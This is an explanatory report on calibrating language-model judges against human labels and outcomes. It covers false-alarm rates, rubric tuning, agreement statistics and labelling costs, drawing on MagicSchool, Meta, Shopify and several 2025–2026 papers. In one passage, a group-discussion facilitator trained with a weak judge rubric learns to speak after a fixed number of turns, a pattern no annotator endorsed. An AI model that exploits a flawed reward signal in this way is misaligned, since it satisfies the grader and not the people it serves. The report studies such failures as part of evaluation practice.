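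The test requires 300 human grades here, but after that the judge might replace an annotator on thousands of outputs. The test is easier to pass when annotators disagree a lot, because the judge then only has to do as well as people who agree poorly with one another. That may be reasonable for matters of taste, but for medical advice a pass may show only that the annotators need better guidelines.

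A judge that passes the test still needs correction. If a team replaces one of three annotators with the judge, the other two can outvote many of its errors. If the team replaces all three, the judge's biases affect every grade, whereas the errors of different people partly cancel out. A judge slightly more accurate than each annotator could then give a less accurate average than the three of them together. Arawjo recommends correcting judge scores with a random sample of human labels, however high the agreement, and aiming for at least 30 labels for each system or version compared.

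## Reports from teams that run judges in working systems

Teams that use judges every day can report things that experiments usually leave out, such as how many flags people have to read and what happens when a supplier upgrades the judge model. But they rarely have a comparison group. If a judge improves after people spend a month rewriting its prompt, the team can't tell how much it would have improved with an optimizer, or with a newer model and the old prompt. Continuing to run the old judge on a small sample would provide part of that comparison, but few teams report doing so.

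### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool runs 21 judges on the output of its lesson planners, classroom chatbots and other school tools. Each judge checks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, praising too much or stopping halfway through an answer. The judges review output afterwards and don't block any of it, since a separate moderation system alerts teachers in real time. Analysts look at what the judges flag and decide whether the product needs to change.

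Such a queue can fill with false alarms even when the judge is accurate, because real failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are bad, and a judge catches all of them but also fails 1% of the good ones. Analysts then receive about 110 flags, of which 100 are false.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second model re-examined all 140,000 failures that MagicSchool's judges had flagged in six months of evaluations and did not confirm 94% of them. The pass rate for factual accuracy once fell from 97% to 11% in a day because a supplier had upgraded the judge model. Staff had to investigate to confirm that the product itself had not got worse.

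The team made three changes:

- Repeated runs. The same model applies the same rubric up to five times, and an output enters the main queue only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most outputs need only about one call.
- A separate choice of model for each judge. GPT-5.4 suited checks that resemble a checklist, such as mathematics, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better on tone and writing.
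- Softer rubrics. Depending on the judge, the new wording says to pass debatable cases, to ignore isolated lapses, or to consider the response as a whole instead of failing it on one item in a list.

The judge for excessive praise, for example, used to fail any response with three phrases of praise close together, so it also failed warm but useful feedback on students' work. Its softened rubric fails a response only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise crowds out the teaching.

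The judge runs several times on each case. Analysts first see the cases on which every run agreed, and split verdicts go into a low-priority record. This reverses the usual practice of sending uncertain cases to people first. It suits a team that is looking for product faults and can tolerate missing a few, but Rohlfs and colleagues warn against using it for front-line moderation.

The repeated runs also helped less than they would have if the judge's errors were independent from run to run. In that case, three runs would reduce a 1% false alarm rate to one in a million. In an early trial with three of the most serious failure types, going from one run to three cut flags by only about 40%. Most flags recurred in all three runs, presumably because the model interpreted the rubric the same way each time. Judging by the team's records, rubric edits seem to have improved precision the most, although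 the team never tested the three changes separately.

Staff checked the flags that the old and new judges raised on 2,482 synthetic test cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Share of flags that were real failures | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False alarms fell by 99%. If an analyst needs five minutes per flag, reading the old flags would take 334 hours, or 14 hours per real failure. Reading the new ones would take about 7 hours, or 10 minutes per real failure.

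The number of real failures rose partly because the team also made some rubrics stricter about the failures that mattered most. Thirty of the 43 were malformed or truncated responses. These are worth fixing, but catching them is little evidence of how well the judges detect subtler problems such as bias.

The results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose its final settings on the same 2,482 cases. It also checked the two sets of flags differently, using fixed rules to dismiss many of the old ones but reading all the new ones by hand. The team left five other judges out of the main results. These check whether a response followed its instructions, and they still flagged between 2% and 21% of the cases.

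To check that judges with softer rubrics still caught serious failures, the team wrote 570 synthetic failures, 12 to 79 per judge. The new judges caught all of them, while the old judges had caught 73% to 100%, depending on the type of failure. A perfect score on 12 cases is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

The team also used these cases to choose the judges. A judge for the most serious failures had to catch every one before the team would deploy it, so those judges were guaranteed a perfect score. Staff had also removed borderline cases and those on which people and model judges disagreed. The test therefore shows that the judges still catch blatant failures. A hint of distress in the middle of a homework question is harder to catch. One such case in the main test set got past several candidate rubrics before the team found one that flagged it.

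A data scientist who had been a classroom teacher led the work, and another data scientist and two senior engineers reviewed the judges. Rohlfs and colleagues do not report how many hours this took. If each of the four spent two weeks, or 320 hours in total, the work would have saved as much time as it took after sparing analysts 3,840 false alarms at five minutes each. Those alarms would be about 3% of the unconfirmed flags from the previous six months, so the team probably made up the time quickly if analysts had been reading even a small share of those flags.

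### Tuning a judge on a few dozen cases

Research teams often tune judges with far fewer cases. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents to which another model had added short comments about the values at stake. They needed a judge to help choose the model that would write the comments. Six of the researchers wrote 120 reviews of 83 sample comments, and the team then revised the judge's prompt about 50 times with help from an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6.

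The researchers compared the judge's reasoning with the reviewers' notes and rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason. An optimizer given only scores could not have made this comparison. The judge's agreement with the reviewers (kappa) rose from 0.37 to 0.55.

Some of that 0.18 rise in kappa may be luck, because the same prompt's kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs. If 50 equally good prompts had measured kappas that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest would be about 0.11 above the average. The team knew about this problem, so it tested changes one at a time and ignored small movements in kappa. The rise is probably not all noise, but its true size is uncertain.

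The team kept a quarter of the documents out of the tuning, which is good practice, but a quarter of 83 comments is only about 21. If a judge agreed with people on 17 of 21 comments, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 58% to 95%. The paper does not specify whether the kappa of 0.55 comes from the held-out comments. Reviewers were also adding and discussing reviews while the prompt changed, and Minder and colleagues call the figures illustrative.

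The 120 reviews still had a large influence, because the team used the finished judge to choose the model that commented on 51.4 million documents. The judge scored 5,000 comments from each of four models and accepted 95.4% of the chosen model's comments. People might have accepted fewer, because the team had already tuned each model's prompt to satisfy this judge.

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a judge to train an AI facilitator for group discussions. The judge compares two actions the facilitator could take at a given moment, one of which may be staying silent. With the first rubric, the judge's kappa with human annotators was only 0.29. The facilitator trained with that rubric learned to speak after every fixed number of turns, a rule no annotator had endorsed.

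Twenty annotators cast 200 votes on 50 such moments, four on each. The researchers studied the disagreements and noticed that people considered how the conversation was going before they compared the options. The new rubric makes the judge classify the conversation before comparing the options, for example as productive, confused or stalled, and quote evidence for its choice. Kappa rose to 0.70 and raw agreement reached 80%. All the remaining disagreements were on moments where the annotators had split two against two.

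Liu and colleagues measured this agreement on the same 50 moments they had used to rewrite the rubric, and they report no test on other moments. In such a test, a correction counts as a success even if it works for only one case. Suppose the old judge had agreed with the annotators on 28 of the 50 moments, and the new rubric corrected 12 more. If half of those corrections depended on quirks in those moments, the judge would agree with people on about 68% of new moments instead of 80%. Agichtein and colleagues found something similar in their search experiments, where correcting programs after seeing their errors did not improve agreement on other documents.

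The instruction to assess the conversation first is general enough that it may well work elsewhere. In 462 live conversations with the trained facilitator, participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking than earlier groups whose facilitators had followed prompts written by experts. But the researchers did not assign groups to facilitators at random. They also did not test a facilitator trained with the old rubric in live groups, so the comparison cannot show how much rewriting the rubric contributed.

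Shopify's *Building production ready agentic systems* reports that repeated changes to the prompts raised its judges' kappa from 0.02 to 0.61, against a human baseline of 0.69. The final kappa is more informative than the size of the rise, because a judge that starts at chance level can gain a lot from obvious corrections. Shopify then randomly replaces the judge with a person in some conversations, and trusts the judge if it is difficult to tell which of them gave the grade.

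### Using outcomes instead of human labels

AutoRefine, Meta's system for calibrating code judges, learns from test results or engineers' decisions to merge or abandon a change. In each round, the judge grades a set of past changes. A language model then reads the cases where the verdict differs from the outcome and proposes edits to the judge's prompt. Each new reason to fail a change must come with a new reason to pass one, so that the judge does not drift towards rejecting everything. After at most five rounds, AutoRefine uses a separate set of changes to choose which prompt to keep.

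This worked well when the outcomes came from tests. On 85 coding tasks, 13 of them failures, Shahidi and colleagues raised the judge's agreement with the tests from 0.36 to 0.60 (Scott's pi). The share of failures the judge caught rose from 50% to 64%, and the share of its fail verdicts that were correct rose from 42% to 68%. Changing only the pass mark would have raised agreement to 0.42 at most. The judge could also compare each change with a known solution, which many teams would not have.

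Decisions to merge or abandon a change are noisier labels. Engineers may abandon a change because it duplicates other work, and a clean-up bot closes some old changes automatically. A second model, called the teacher, screens these labels and sets aside any it cannot explain. Among abandoned changes for which reviewers gave a reason in their comments, the reason was a visible fault in 13 of the 19 the teacher kept and 14 of the 38 it set aside. Screening therefore improved the labels, but about a third of those kept were still misleading, and some useful ones were discarded.

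The researchers also tested the teacher by reversing a quarter of the labels in a set of 185 changes. The teacher set aside 13 of the 24 merged changes relabelled as abandoned, but only 3 of the 22 abandoned changes relabelled as merged, which reduced the share of wrong labels from 25% to just 20%. A judge trained on the remaining labels would still learn to accept many bad changes that look fine.

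The recalibrated judge was also much better at recognizing good changes than bad ones. On 43 recent changes, it passed 18 of the 20 that engineers had merged, compared with 12 for the old judge. It failed 12 of the 23 that they had abandoned, compared with 11 for the old judge. This suited Meta, which mainly wanted to avoid losing good changes, but about half of the abandoned changes still passed. The loop had used 26 of the 43 changes to select the prompt. On the other 17, the 95% interval for the rise in Scott's pi runs from 0 to 0.74.

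Unlike most case reports, this one ran the old judge on the same changes, so the gain cannot be due to newer or easier changes. It does not include a judge that a person rewrote by hand.

Outcomes are convenient for keeping a judge calibrated because engineers produce new ones as they work. They become less reliable once the engineers can see the judge's verdicts. If a fail verdict leads someone to abandon a change, the next calibration will count that verdict as correct. Of the 43 recent changes, 36 dated from before the verdicts were added to the workflow, and the gain was slightly larger on those. A team that recalibrates regularly could hide the verdicts on a random sample of changes to keep getting independent outcomes.

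### The price of a reliable standard

Many tasks have no outcome to learn from, so people must supply the labels, and careful labels are expensive. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a test with 2,458 items. In each item, the judge must decide whether a research report or the record of a coding session meets one criterion. Two groups independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers rechecked the rest.

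The labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work, or 12 minutes per finished label. At a US reference rate of $49 an hour, it would cost about $24,500, though this is an estimate, not what the team paid. The hours don't include writing the criteria, which came from existing datasets.

Labelling everything twice was useful because the best judges are now about as accurate as a careful person. Peng and colleagues compared each human group's original labels with the final ones, and the groups averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding sessions. The best models scored 94.7% and 89.4%. If one group's labels had been the standard, a perfect judge would have appeared to make mistakes. Reusing the labels also reduces the labelling time per model. The researchers tested 18 models on them, which works out at about 28 hours per model.

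The time a judge can save depends heavily on the task. The next table shows how long 200 labels would take at the rates in three reports. The second row uses ratings from *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), in which physicians rated AI-written summaries of patients' records.

| Task | Minutes per label | Hours for 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
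| Reviewing a code change at Meta | About 5 | 17 |
| Rating a patient summary on nine qualities | About 10 | 33 |
| Checking one criterion in a long report or coding session, with two labellers and rechecking | About 12 | 41 |

A judge whose scores have a squared correlation of 0.5 with human labels would halve these hours if it scored plenty of examples. That would save 8 to 20 hours per evaluation, not counting the time spent building the judge.

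The clinical study *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger saving. Its best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated a patient summary in 22 seconds for 5 cents. A physician took about 600 seconds, so the judge reduced the time per rating by 96%.

This figure compares a computer's running time with a person's working time. The judge saves a physician's ten minutes only when the physician no longer has to rate the summary. The judge's speed therefore hardly affects the labour saved, which depends on how many summaries physicians still rate as a check.

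The 96% also excludes the work needed to create the judge. Seven physicians had already produced 779 ratings, which would take about 130 hours at ten minutes each. Before that, nine experts designed the rating form over three rounds, and the physicians attended a training session and practised on sample cases. Croxford and colleagues used the ratings to develop and test their judges, and repeatedly revised the prompt.

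The judge would have to replace 779 more ratings to recover the physicians' rating time alone, or about 866 if physicians kept checking one summary in ten. Counting all of that time against the judge is rather harsh, since a hospital needs a good rating form whether people or models use it. A hospital that adopted the finished judge could skip most of this work but would still need to test the judge on its own records. If three physicians each rated 40 summaries for that test, they would need about 20 hours.

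Croxford and colleagues took the median of seven 22-second runs and compared it with the median of the physicians' scores on 40 summaries kept out of development. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between numerical ratings, was 0.818. A hospital that used only one run might not get the same agreement, though seven runs would still cost only about 35 cents.

*The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026), a study of how job advertisements describe collaboration and communication, cites the 96% reduction. Two people still labelled all 1,000 advertisements in the study, with language models as a third annotator. On the 500 advertisements for machine-learning jobs, the two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.97 for collaboration and 0.91 for communication. Their kappas with the chosen models were between 0.68 and 0.75.

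A majority vote decided each label, so the models could change the result only where the two people disagreed. The models' explanations did draw attention to evidence the people had missed. Azamnouri and colleagues suggest that future users could label only borderline cases and do occasional audits. That would save a lot of work if the models recognized which cases were borderline, but the study did not test this.
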